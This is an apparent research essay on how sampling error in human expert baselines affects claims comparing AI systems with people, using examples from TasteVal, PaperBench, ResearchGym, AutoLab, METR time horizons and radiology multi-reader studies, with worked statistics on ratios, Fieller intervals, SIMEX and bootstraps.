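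Even a small sampling error from the human experts would widen the performance multiplier's interval enough to include 1. The multiplier's logarithm is 0.131, and the published interval implies a standard error of 0.066. The interval would reach 1 at a standard error of 0.067, which requires a human contribution of about 0.01, or 1%. (Using only the lower half of each published interval, the required contribution is 0.03 here and 0.24 for the compute multiplier.) If experts' scores on each task had a standard deviation of only 10% of the reference, the human contribution with three experts per task would be 0.028, and the lower end of the interval would fall to 0.99. Human results on TasteVal varied widely, so the true contribution is probably greater.

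The compute multiplier is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the same human results as the performance lead. A multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's final score after roughly 17 of its 40 hours, then got about 14% further in the remaining 23. If the best human result on each task had been about 14% higher, the model would have needed nearly its whole budget to match it, and both leads would have almost disappeared. Recruiting five experts per task instead of three raises the expected best score by 0.32 times the spread among experts. If that spread were 44% of the reference score, the two extra experts would be expected to raise the reference by about 14%, which would erase the performance lead.

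### Why a strong reference still helps

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited specialists and paid for literature reviews, and they also checked whether the set-up had held people back. The monitor rejected 5.6 proposed experiments per human run, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run, about three quarters of the human rejections being for descriptions that lacked necessary details. But a rejection used no computing time, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing. They found no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have let the experts overtake the models.

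Using the best attempt as the reference gives a claim about the average expert a large margin of safety. With three experts on each of seven tasks, the best attempts average 0.85 spreads above the population mean, with a standard error of 0.28 spreads. They would average below the population mean in only about one study in 700. A larger expert spread increases the error but also increases the distance between the best attempt and the mean. Under the assumptions above, Opus 5.5's lead over the average expert in compute efficiency stays above 2.4 standard errors however large the spread is.

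So TasteVal gives good evidence that Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the average expert of the kind recruited, at least on tasks like these. It gives much weaker evidence that the model would beat the best of another three such experts, and very little evidence about how it compares with the best people in the field. The argument is slightly weaker because some tasks had fewer experts than others, and the best of two is only 0.56 spreads above the mean.

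### The trend and the level

Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any particular model's multiplier. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7–5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

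Sampling error from the human experts affects the trend across models much less than the level of each model's multiplier. If the experts on one task happened to be weak, every model's multiplier on that task is too high. When the error is the same factor for every model, it moves the whole trend line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the errors of individual models are large but closely correlated, because results on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

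An error in the human reference level also shifts the estimated date when models overtook it. At one doubling every 3.0 months, an error of 0.25 log units in the reference shifts that date by about one month, so human sampling error matters little for estimating roughly when models reached expert level on TasteVal. For the slower performance trend, an error of 14% shifts the date by nearly three months.

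The errors would cancel completely only if they were the same for every model. A weak model's multiplier depends on how quickly the experts reached a low score, while a strong model's depends on how good the experts' final results were. A different group of experts might have started faster without finishing better, which would lower the weak models' multipliers and make the trend steeper. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the experts' skill can affect the doubling time. They repeated the analysis with different ways of linking models to the references, including measuring every model directly against the experts, and the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. These checks reuse the same experts' results, so they can't show how the trend would change with different experts.

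### PaperBench and a claim that humans are better

A best-of-*k* reference makes for a cautious test of whether AI beats people, but a less cautious one when the claim is that people beat AI, as in PaperBench. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. Starace and colleagues concluded that models did not yet outperform the human baseline. The result dates from April 2025 and does not cover current models.

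The gap is 14.8 percentage points. If the average participant had been as good as o1, the best of three would still have been ahead by 0.85 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 17.5 points among experts would explain the whole gap. If experts varied only as much as o1's runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, taking the best attempt would explain 6 points and leave people about 9 points ahead. The unpublished first-week scores would show which case is closer to the truth.

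Giving more time only to the expert who was ahead on each paper after one week probably made the reference slightly lower than a full best of three, because another expert might have finished ahead with the same extra time. If scores after one week have a correlation of 0.8 with final scores, the early leader's expected final score is 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three.

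Using the best human attempt as the baseline also affects the finding that people overtake AI when both have longer to work. In PaperBench, o1 was ahead at first, but it made little progress after the first hour and fell behind the human baseline after 24 hours. That baseline follows the participant selected for doing best. The average participant would probably have overtaken o1 later and, if the experts' scores varied enough, might not have overtaken it within 48 hours.

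### Published results as references

Some benchmarks use an existing solution as the reference instead of recruiting baseliners. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that received oral, spotlight or similar recognition at machine-learning conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code, left the earlier methods in place, and asked AI agents to invent something better. An agent's main score is its result divided by the paper's result, which they call a "soft upper bound" on human performance.

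A published method used as the reference is the best of an unknown number of tries. Researchers may have tested dozens of ideas before finding the one they published. Conference reviewers then singled out their paper, and Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five from 1,387 papers recognized in this way. They confirmed that the removed methods reproduced the published scores with only small deviations, which makes the measurement reliable but doesn't reveal how many attempts came before each method.

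Without knowing *k*, the number of attempts the reference is the best of, we can't say what beating it proves. If the published result is like a single random attempt, up to 95% of researchers could still do better than an agent that beats it. If it is like the best of 100 attempts, up to 3% could. We also can't conclude that an agent that fails to reach the reference is worse than the average researcher, who would usually fail too.

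An agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.39 on average over 15 runs, three on each task. Counting only the best run on each task, the average was 0.76. In one run, on a method for explaining predictions about time series, the agent surpassed the published solution with a score of 1.07. This score averages two measures. The agent beat the paper on one, by 0.589 to 0.463, but scored 0.525 on the other, below both the paper's 0.602 and the 0.573 of an earlier method supplied with the task. The comparison is between the best of 15 AI runs and the best of an unknown number of human attempts. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that such agents can occasionally reach the state of the art but do so unreliably, which is a fair reading of one success in 15 runs.

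### Expert-written solutions as references

AutoLab uses solutions that people wrote specifically to serve as reference points. Senior researchers and engineers contributed tasks based on problems they had met in their own work. Each task has a working but slow or weak starting solution and a better human-written one that the AI system never sees. On system tasks, Xu and colleagues typically required the human solution to improve on the starting solution by at least a factor of ten. This ensures that there is room for progress, but it doesn't ensure that the human solution is the best its author could produce, or show how long the author worked on it.

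The references therefore differ greatly in strength. One task is to find a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Its reference uses 60 comparisons, a result from the research literature that Xu and colleagues describe as optimal, so no system could be expected to beat it. Another task is to speed up attention, a core calculation in language models, on a single processor thread. The starting code takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds, and three other models reached 50 to 80.

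Opus 4.6's average score was better than the human reference on 11 of the 15 system tasks but on only one of the four tasks that involve programming graphics chips. The model may be worse at programming graphics chips, or the people who wrote those references may have been better or worked harder. One reference solution per task is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An average AutoLab score also isn't a percentage of expert performance, because the score for matching the human solution varies by task. A match earns 0.5 on 21 tasks, where scores depend on the logarithm of the improvement. It earns the maximum of 1 on 13 tasks, and 0.95 and 0.87 on the other two. A system that exactly matched every human solution would average 0.70. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, and Li and colleagues later measured 0.74 for Opus 4.7 with different supporting software.

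These averages are close to what a system equal to the reference authors would get, but they could also come from large leads on some tasks and failures on others. Their interpretation depends on how strong the 36 human solutions are, which is unknown. Xu and colleagues could measure part of this uncertainty by asking a second expert to solve some tasks independently. Two solutions on each of 12 tasks would give 12 degrees of freedom for estimating how much reference solutions vary, if both experts worked for a similar time and scores were on a comparable scale.

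## Dividing by an uncertain human number

Many evaluators divide an AI system's score by the human reference score, so a result of 1 means the two are equal. An error in the human reference therefore changes every normalised score by the same factor. For example, if the experts who took part scored 20% below the average for their field, every normalised score is 25% too high.

### The error of a ratio

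Suppose an AI system averages 0.55 on a task, with a standard error of 0.02, and a few experts average 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10. The normalised score is 1.10. If both errors are fairly small compared with the scores, then

(standard error of ratio / ratio)² ≈ (standard error of AI score / AI score)² + (standard error of human score / human score)²

*Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, gives this approximation with an extra term for cases where the numerator and divisor vary together. That term is zero here because AI runs and human attempts are independent.

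The AI score has a relative error of 3.6% and the human score one of 20%. Their ratio therefore has a relative error of 20.3%, with 97% of the variance coming from the human score. On a log scale, the 95% interval for the ratio is ln 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.203, which converts back to 0.74 to 1.64. Quadrupling the number of AI runs would barely change the interval (0.74 to 1.63), but quadrupling the number of experts would narrow it to 0.89 to 1.36.

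An evaluator who treats the human score as exact would report an interval of 1.02 to 1.18 and conclude that the system beats the average expert. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio only about 27% of the time. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and found several published psychology studies that had used it. In his simulations it failed whenever the divisor had a larger relative error than the numerator, as is usual when AI runs are cheaper than experts.

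### Why a noisy divisor raises the average ratio

Suppose the true human average is 0.50, and a study is equally likely to recruit experts who average 0.40 or 0.60. The ratio of a system's score of 0.55 to the human average is 1.38 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. These ratios average 1.15, which is above the true ratio of 1.10, because underestimating the human average by 0.10 raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

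For small errors,

average ratio ≈ true ratio × (1 + (relative standard error of human score)²)

A 20% relative error therefore inflates normalised scores by about 4% on average, and a 40% error inflates them by 16% or more. A system exactly as good as the average expert would tend to appear slightly better.

Averaging over tasks doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same direction on every task. With seven tasks and a 20% human error on each, the random error of the average ratio falls to about 8%, but the bias stays at 4%. Dividing the AI total over the seven tasks by the human total reduces the bias to about 0.6%, but gives more weight to tasks with larger scores. Taking the geometric mean of the seven ratios reduces the bias from 4% to about 2%. Statisticians have also proposed corrections to the ratio, though Franz reports that in practice they seem to do little better than the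 plain ratio.

### Fieller's interval and a divisor near zero

The log-scale interval relies on an approximation that breaks down when the human score could be close to zero. Fieller's method, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s, avoids it. For each candidate ratio *r*, the evaluator tests whether AI score − *r* × human score differs significantly from zero. The interval contains every *r* for which it does not, meaning every *r* that satisfies

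(AI score − *r* × human score)² ≤ 1.96² × (AI standard error² + *r*² × human standard error²)

In the example this gives 0.78 to 1.82, not far from the log-scale interval. Franz considers simpler approximations safe when the divisor's standard error is less than a third of the divisor, and here it is a fifth.

If the AI score is exact, Fieller's interval is the AI score divided by each end of the human interval. When the evaluator has only three experts and must estimate the standard error of 0.10 from their scores alone, the *t* multiplier is 4.30. This gives a human interval of 0.07 to 0.93, and an interval for the ratio of 0.59 to 7.9.

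Many benchmarks also subtract the score of a starting solution before dividing:

normalised score = (AI score − starting score) / (human score − starting score)

The subtraction makes the divisor smaller without reducing its standard error. The table uses the same AI and human scores as before, with 1.96 as the multiplier.

| Starting score | Human gain (standard error 0.10) | AI gain (standard error 0.02) | Normalised score | Fieller's 95% interval |
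|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.78 to 1.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.62 to 63 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.33 | above 0.56 or below −4.3 |

In the last row the human gain doesn't differ significantly from zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. The negative values correspond to the average expert ending up below the starting solution. If experts can always hand in the starting solution unchanged, we can rule that out, but we can conclude only that the ratio is at least 0.56. If a second model gained only 0.02 in the last row, neither its gain nor the experts' would differ significantly from zero, and Fieller's interval would include every number.

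Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) explain in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that practitioners often avoid Fieller's method because its unbounded intervals look odd. They also cite proofs that any method that always gives a finite interval, such as the ordinary bootstrap, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one real dataset that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method he applied gave one below 10.

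An evaluator who only wants to know whether the AI system beats the average expert does not need to divide. In all three rows, the system leads by 0.05, with a 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.25.

### Every model is divided by the same number

As in TasteVal, an error in the human reference shifts the results of every model scored against the same people. Suppose a company releases three models, one a year, that score 0.44, 0.55 and 0.69 on a task. The table shows how their normalised scores depend on the true human average.

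| Model | Score | Human average 0.40 | Human average 0.50 | Human average 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Year 2 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Year 3 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.15 |

The models rank in the same order in every column and improve by 25% a year, because the human score cancels when we divide one model's result by another's. But the date when the trend reaches human level depends on the experts' average score. It is five months before the first release if they average 0.40, seven months after it if they average 0.50, and about 17 months after it if they average 0.60.

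Error bars can hide this. With human error included, the first model's bar runs from 0.59 to 1.32 and the second's from 0.74 to 1.64. The bars overlap heavily, yet the second model's score is 1.25 times the first's, with an interval of 1.12 to 1.40 (assuming a standard error of 0.02 for each model). A clearer chart would show only AI error in each model's bar and draw the human error once, as a band around the line at 1, running from 0.68 to 1.48 in this example.

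The cancellation works for a single task, but it can fail when an evaluator averages normalised scores over several tasks, because each task has its own human error. Suppose model A scores 0.80 on one task and 0.40 on another, while model B scores 0.50 and 0.60.

| Human averages on the two tasks | Model A, mean ratio | Model B, mean ratio | Model A, geometric mean | Model B, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
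| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

When model scores are divided by human scores and the ratios are averaged with the ordinary mean, the choice of experts can change which model ranks first. Dividing by a low human score gives a task more weight, so a task on which the experts happened to do badly counts for too much. The geometric mean gives the same order whatever the human scores are. Computer engineers had the same problem when they compared machines by their speed relative to a reference machine, and *How not to lie with statistics* recommends the geometric mean for that reason. Critics reply that this consistent order can still be wrong, because the geometric mean of running times isn't proportional to the total time a machine needs.

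Even with the geometric mean, errors in the human numbers leave the models' ranking unchanged only if every model attempts the same tasks. When a model refuses a task, as the leading model did in TasteVal, the error in that task's human number affects the other models' averages but not its own.

The cancellation also fails if the evaluator transforms the scores nonlinearly. Some evaluators cap normalised scores at 1 so that one very high score can't dominate the average. With a human average of 0.50, the second and third models above would then tie at 1, while with 0.60 the third would lead. A pass mark set at the human average has a stronger effect, because a small error in the mark can turn every run by a model on that task from a failure into a success. The apparent growth rate then depends partly on chance variation in the human scores.

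### Google's human-normalised research scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a human-normalised score to judge research capability. The company sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. One is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

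As evidence, Google DeepMind ran the model on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that was also part of METR's original task suite. Each score is relative to a human-written solution. The model had 16 attempts of two hours each, and on four of the tasks only the best attempt counted. The 95% error bars come from resampling 24 AI runs. Google DeepMind took the human results from the original RE-Bench study and gave no uncertainty for the human solutions in its report. It concluded that the overall score was substantially below the level that would trigger an alert, and that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

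Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) later gave the averages as 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for its successor, without intervals. The natural logarithm of 1.27 is 0.24, so 1.27 would be statistically indistinguishable from 1 if the average had a standard error of at least 0.24/1.96, or 0.12. If the average covers the same five tasks and they count about equally, that standard error corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12 × √5, or about 27%, for each human solution. A difference of that size would not be surprising if another qualified person had written each solution.

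This gap in the reporting matters little for the comparison between the two models, since both were scored against the same human solutions. It matters more for the safety judgement, because if the human solutions were unusually strong, the normalised scores are too low and the model is closer to replacing researchers than it appears. With a standard deviation of 27%, the upper end of the interval for a score of 1.27 would be about 1.6. A company that wants a margin of safety should compare that upper end with its alert threshold, if the threshold represents a level of human ability.

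The model card also shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of scale. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human score, which matches the ratio of the two solutions' running times. The table gives the result on two other reasonable scales, and shows how the results would change if the human solution had taken 80 seconds.

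| Scale | Human solution takes 94 seconds | Human solution takes 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of running times | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Seconds saved | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Logarithm of the speed-up | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The same improvement in the human solution lowers the model's score by 15% on the first scale but only 6% on the second.

### Human time as a scale

METR's time horizons use human results in another way. Human completion times mark out the scale on which METR places every model. For a task that takes people a time *t*, METR models an AI system's chance of success as

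chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. Some choices of method have roughly this effect. For example, METR reports that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make its average human times about 25% longer. A researcher who co-wrote the original horizon paper considers consistency more important than which convention METR picks.

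Independent errors on each task are harder to deal with, because they distort the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones. The longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. Errors in the times also flatten the fitted curve, an effect called regression dilution. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and the true *β* is 1, its 50% horizon is 4 hours. If noise reduces *β* to 0.8 while the success rate at one hour stays the same, the horizon rises to 5.7 hours. A weaker model's 50% point lies in the middle of the suite, with plenty of tasks on both sides, so it moves much less.

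### Adding noise in order to remove it

No one can rerun METR's analysis with the true task lengths, but an analyst can make the recorded lengths worse and see what happens. The method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR's analyst applied it as follows, in the same analysis that estimated the noise in human times:

1. Take the estimated noise in each task's length.
2. Multiply each length by additional random noise, with a variance equal to some multiple *λ* of the noise already there. At *λ* = 1, the recorded lengths contain twice their original noise variance.
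3. Recalculate the horizons on 200 such datasets for each value of *λ*, and fit a curve to the way they change.
4. Extend the curve back to *λ* = −1, which represents lengths with no noise.

On average, extra noise raised the horizons of the strongest models, so removing the existing noise should lower them. METR's analyst estimates that the correction could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The range is wide because results varied across the simulated datasets. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, doubling the noise variance left the horizon unchanged in some and increased it by 150% in others. If removing noise has the opposite effect to adding it, these extremes correspond to reductions of 0% and 60%.

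For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon. It shortened the estimated 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time), which should perhaps be about 20% longer.

The correction also depends on which curve the analyst fits. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. I calculated the second and third uncorrected values from the published percentage changes.

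| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate slope for each model | 12.0 | 7.6 | −36% |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | −6% |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | −39% |

The correction brings the three estimates much closer together, which is some evidence that noise in the human times caused part of their disagreement. It has little effect when all models share a slope, as expected if much of the bias comes from a flattened curve.

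SIMEX needs an accurate estimate of the amount and type of noise. If people's times vary more than METR estimated, the correction is too small. The method also can't detect an error that all the times share, such as a pool of baseliners who are slower than the experts a claim is about. As a cruder check that doesn't use the noise estimate, METR's analyst capped every task length at eight hours, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10–15%. This is a mild test because it doesn't correct errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

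In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. All three corrected values lie inside it, but the interval reflects the choice of tasks and variation between AI runs, not noise in the human times.

### What happens to the trend

Because the correction affects only the strongest models, it also changes the trend slightly. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, which is small compared with the dozen or so doublings between 2019 and early 2026 but could account for part of an apparent acceleration over a single year. METR reports that random noise in the human times hardly affected the long-run result, since task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. A colleague of the author's pointed out that a consistent error in the guessed lengths of the longer tasks could still distort the estimate of how much progress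 sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about eight months.

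The same reanalysis found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. Combined with a 30% reduction for noise, this would leave the leading models' horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR's figures. The two corrections come from separate analyses and may overlap, so this estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to apply the SIMEX reduction alone. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger baseliners on harder tasks. If it did, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the others, and the doubling time would be wrong.

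A constant growth rate in horizons also doesn't imply constant growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in measured ability can change a model's estimated horizon a lot.

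### When the human curve is the reference

Human success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% success rate may be an unfair standard on tasks that people often fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing each model's success rate with the human rate at the same task length. The horizon is then the length at which the model's success curve crosses the human curve.

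When a model is nearly as reliable as people at every task length, the two curves are almost parallel, and a tiny change in either can move the point where they cross enormously. The divisor is again near zero, because finding that point means dividing by the difference between the slopes. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. METR had played down these human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The forecast date for reaching human level moved much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

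## Combining uncertainty from people, tasks and AI runs

A comparison might have found a different gap between AI and human scores if it had used other experts, other tasks or another run of the same AI system. An interval for that gap should allow for all three sources of uncertainty, but published intervals often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of experts.

### Adding the variances

Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks scored from 0 to 1. Each task has three human attempts and six AI runs, and the system leads the experts' mean by 0.22 on average. If the three sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

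variance of average lead = *G*²/*T* + *A*²/(*T* × *R*) + human variance

- *T* is the number of tasks and *R* is the number of AI runs on each.
- *G* is the standard deviation of the system's true lead across tasks. The difficulty of a task cancels out to the extent that it affects people and the system equally.
- *A* is the standard deviation between AI runs on the same task.

The human variance depends on who attempts what. In a nested design, each task has its own experts. In a crossed design, the same experts attempt every task. With *E* experts in total,

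human variance, nested = (expert spread)²/*E*

human variance, crossed = skill variance/*E* + (fit and luck variance)/(*E* × *T*)

The crossed formula is another form of the design effect. The table uses assumed values of 0.20 for *G* and 0.10 for *A*, and the earlier expert spread of 0.23, with 70% of its variance coming from skill. Both designs have 24 human attempts.

| Source of error | Standard error, nested (24 experts) | Standard error, crossed (3 experts) |
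|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| AI runs | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| People | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| All three | 0.086 | 0.135 |

People account for 30% of the total variance in the nested design and 71% in the crossed one. If we knew these standard deviations exactly, the 95% interval for the lead would be 0.05 to 0.39 in the nested design and −0.04 to 0.48 in the crossed one. Leaving out the variance from people would give 0.08 to 0.36 in both designs. Ten times as many AI runs would hardly change any of these intervals.

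If the claim is only about these eight tasks, the first term drops out. The nested interval then narrows to between 0.12 and 0.32, but it no longer supports a conclusion about other research tasks.

The nested design also allows a much simpler calculation, because each task's observed lead already includes that task's human error and run error. An evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the eight leads by √8 and use the *t* multiplier for eight observations, 2.36. The interval would typically be 0.02 to 0.42. This calculation fails in the crossed design because an error shared by all eight leads doesn't add to their standard deviation.

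### A bootstrap for all three

For a crossed design, each round of a three-way bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw eight tasks with replacement.
2. Draw three experts with replacement, and use the same three for every task drawn.
3. For each task drawn, draw six of its AI runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the average lead.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results from several thousand rounds. Drawing new experts separately for each task in step 2 would be a mistake, because differences in skill between experts would then average out.

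For a nested design, the evaluator can redraw only the tasks and keep each task's experts and runs with it. Redrawing the experts within each task as well counts part of their error twice. The table shows the standard error that each method would typically give for the invented benchmark.

| Design | True standard error | Redrawing tasks only | Redrawing tasks, people and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
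| Nested, 24 experts | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Crossed, 3 experts | 0.135 | 0.072 | 0.120 |

Both methods come close to the correct standard error in the nested design, but in the crossed design, redrawing only the tasks underestimates it by nearly half. The full bootstrap's estimate is also too low in the crossed design, because redrawing three people understates their variance by about a third. With so few experts, it is better to calculate the human part of the variance from the formula and use a *t* multiplier.

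TasteVal has a nested design, and Jaffe and Sherburn's bootstrap redraws the tasks but not the experts. If the experts on one task happened to be weak, the model's lead on that task is unusually large, and redrawing the tasks widens the interval to reflect this variation. The published intervals for Opus 5.5 therefore already include human error that differs from task to task. Adding a separate allowance for it, as in the earlier calculations of how much human error would close the gap, counts it twice. Those calculations apply only to errors that all the tasks share, which could arise if the experts came from the same few organisations.

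The small number of tasks matters more. With seven tasks, the interval should use a *t* critical value of 2.45 instead of 1.96, and the bootstrap slightly understates the variation between tasks. Correcting for both would make the intervals roughly a quarter to a third wider, and the lower ends for both of Opus 5.5's multipliers would fall to about 1 or slightly below.

### Radiology's version of the problem

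Radiologists have faced the same problem for decades. To compare two kinds of scan, a hospital asks several radiologists, called readers, to judge the same patients' images, called cases. Both the readers and the cases are samples. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, such a study usually has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones. The design is common enough that Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, set out to review at least 50 studies from 2005 to 2013.

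The usual score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC summarizes a reader's performance on a whole set of cases, so it is hard to see how much each case contributed.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this in 1992 with the jackknife, a method that leaves out one case at a time. For each reader and each case, they calculate a pseudovalue:

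pseudovalue = *K* × AUC on all *K* cases − (*K* − 1) × AUC without this case

Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.850 on 100 cases and 0.848 when one case is left out. The pseudovalue for that case is 100 × 0.850 − 99 × 0.848, or about 1.05. It is above the reader's AUC because including the case raised the score. The analysis then treats the pseudovalues as scores on single cases and splits their variation into parts due to readers, cases and the type of scan.

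Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method works with the AUCs directly. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives their model as

AUC = overall mean + effect of the test + effect of the reader + reader's response to this test + error

Readers' errors are correlated because all the readers judged the same cases, so a sample with many difficult tumours lowers every reader's AUC. The model treats both readers and cases as random, so its conclusions extend to other readers and cases. Researchers still use both methods. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used the pseudovalues, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette model.

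These methods compare two tests that the same people use, so researchers had to adapt them for AI systems that work alone. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists*, a draft textbook chapter on computer-aided detection (CAD), describes two earlier attempts. Hupse and colleagues used a *t*-test to compare a CAD system with nine radiologists on 200 mammograms. The test allows for uncertainty from the choice of radiologists but treats the mammograms as fixed. Kooi and colleagues wanted to allow for uncertainty from both radiologists and mammograms. Their software required two sets of ratings from each reader, so they entered the algorithm's ratings four times, as if each of the four radiologists had produced them in a second reading. They found no significant difference (*p* = 0.253).

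The chapter proposes a simpler solution, which is to subtract the AI system's AUC from each radiologist's AUC on the same cases. The differences then follow the Obuchowski–Rockette model for a single test, and the average difference has the variance

*S*/*J* + (*V* − *C*)/*J* + *C*

Here *J* is the number of readers and *S* is the variance of their true skill. *V* is the variance of one reader's difference over different samples of cases, and *C* is the covariance between two readers' differences, which arises because they read the same cases. The researcher estimates *V* and *C* by leaving out one case at a time. On real data, the subtraction method gave the same *p*-value as entering the AI ratings several times. But copying the ratings led to an estimate of zero variation between radiologists, which is plainly wrong, while subtraction gave a realistic estimate. Both methods gave wider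 intervals than the analysis that treated the cases as fixed.

The last term, *C*, doesn't shrink as readers are added. Suppose *S* is 0.0016, *V* is 0.0010 and *C* is 0.0006. The standard error is 0.032 with five readers and 0.026 with twenty. Keeping five readers but doubling the number of cases, which halves *V* and *C*, also gives 0.026.

### What research benchmarks lack

A radiologist can read dozens of scans in a day, so it is practical to ask every radiologist in a study to read every case. But an expert who attempted all eight TasteVal tasks, at the median of 67 hours per attempt, would work for 536 hours, or more than 13 full-time weeks. Few people would be specialists in all eight.

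Radiologists have methods for designs that are not fully crossed. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* pooled nine datasets using software that can handle separate groups of readers with separate sets of cases. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) applied meta-analysis to a mammography study in which every reader saw different cases, treating each reader's results as a small study. The simple average of the readers' results fell below the 95% band around the fitted curve for human performance, so comparing an AI system with that average would have overstated how well the system performed relative to the readers.

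Both approaches still need many cases per reader. With hundreds of scans, a researcher can estimate one radiologist's accuracy and how uncertain that estimate is. An expert who attempts one research task provides only one score. A research benchmark could use the design with separate groups by asking each group of experts to attempt several shorter tasks in their own field.

The radiology methods also assume that the AI system's scores barely vary between runs. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* treats the system's score on a given set of cases as fixed, because repeated runs of a detection algorithm vary much less than radiologists do. This assumption isn't safe for AI agents doing research, because o1's scores varied considerably between runs on the same PaperBench paper. An evaluator who borrows the method should add a separate term for variation between AI runs.

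### Five detectives and GPT-5

Leelawat and Griffin (2026) carried out the full three-way calculation in *Watson & Holmes*. They adapted a detective board game into a reasoning test. The player reads an introduction to a case, then visits locations one at a time and answers questions after each visit. The score runs from 0 to 3 and rewards solving the case and solving it early. Five computer science undergraduates at University College London each attempted the same 11 scored cases, so the design is crossed. The AI models attempted the same cases, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, each completed five full runs.

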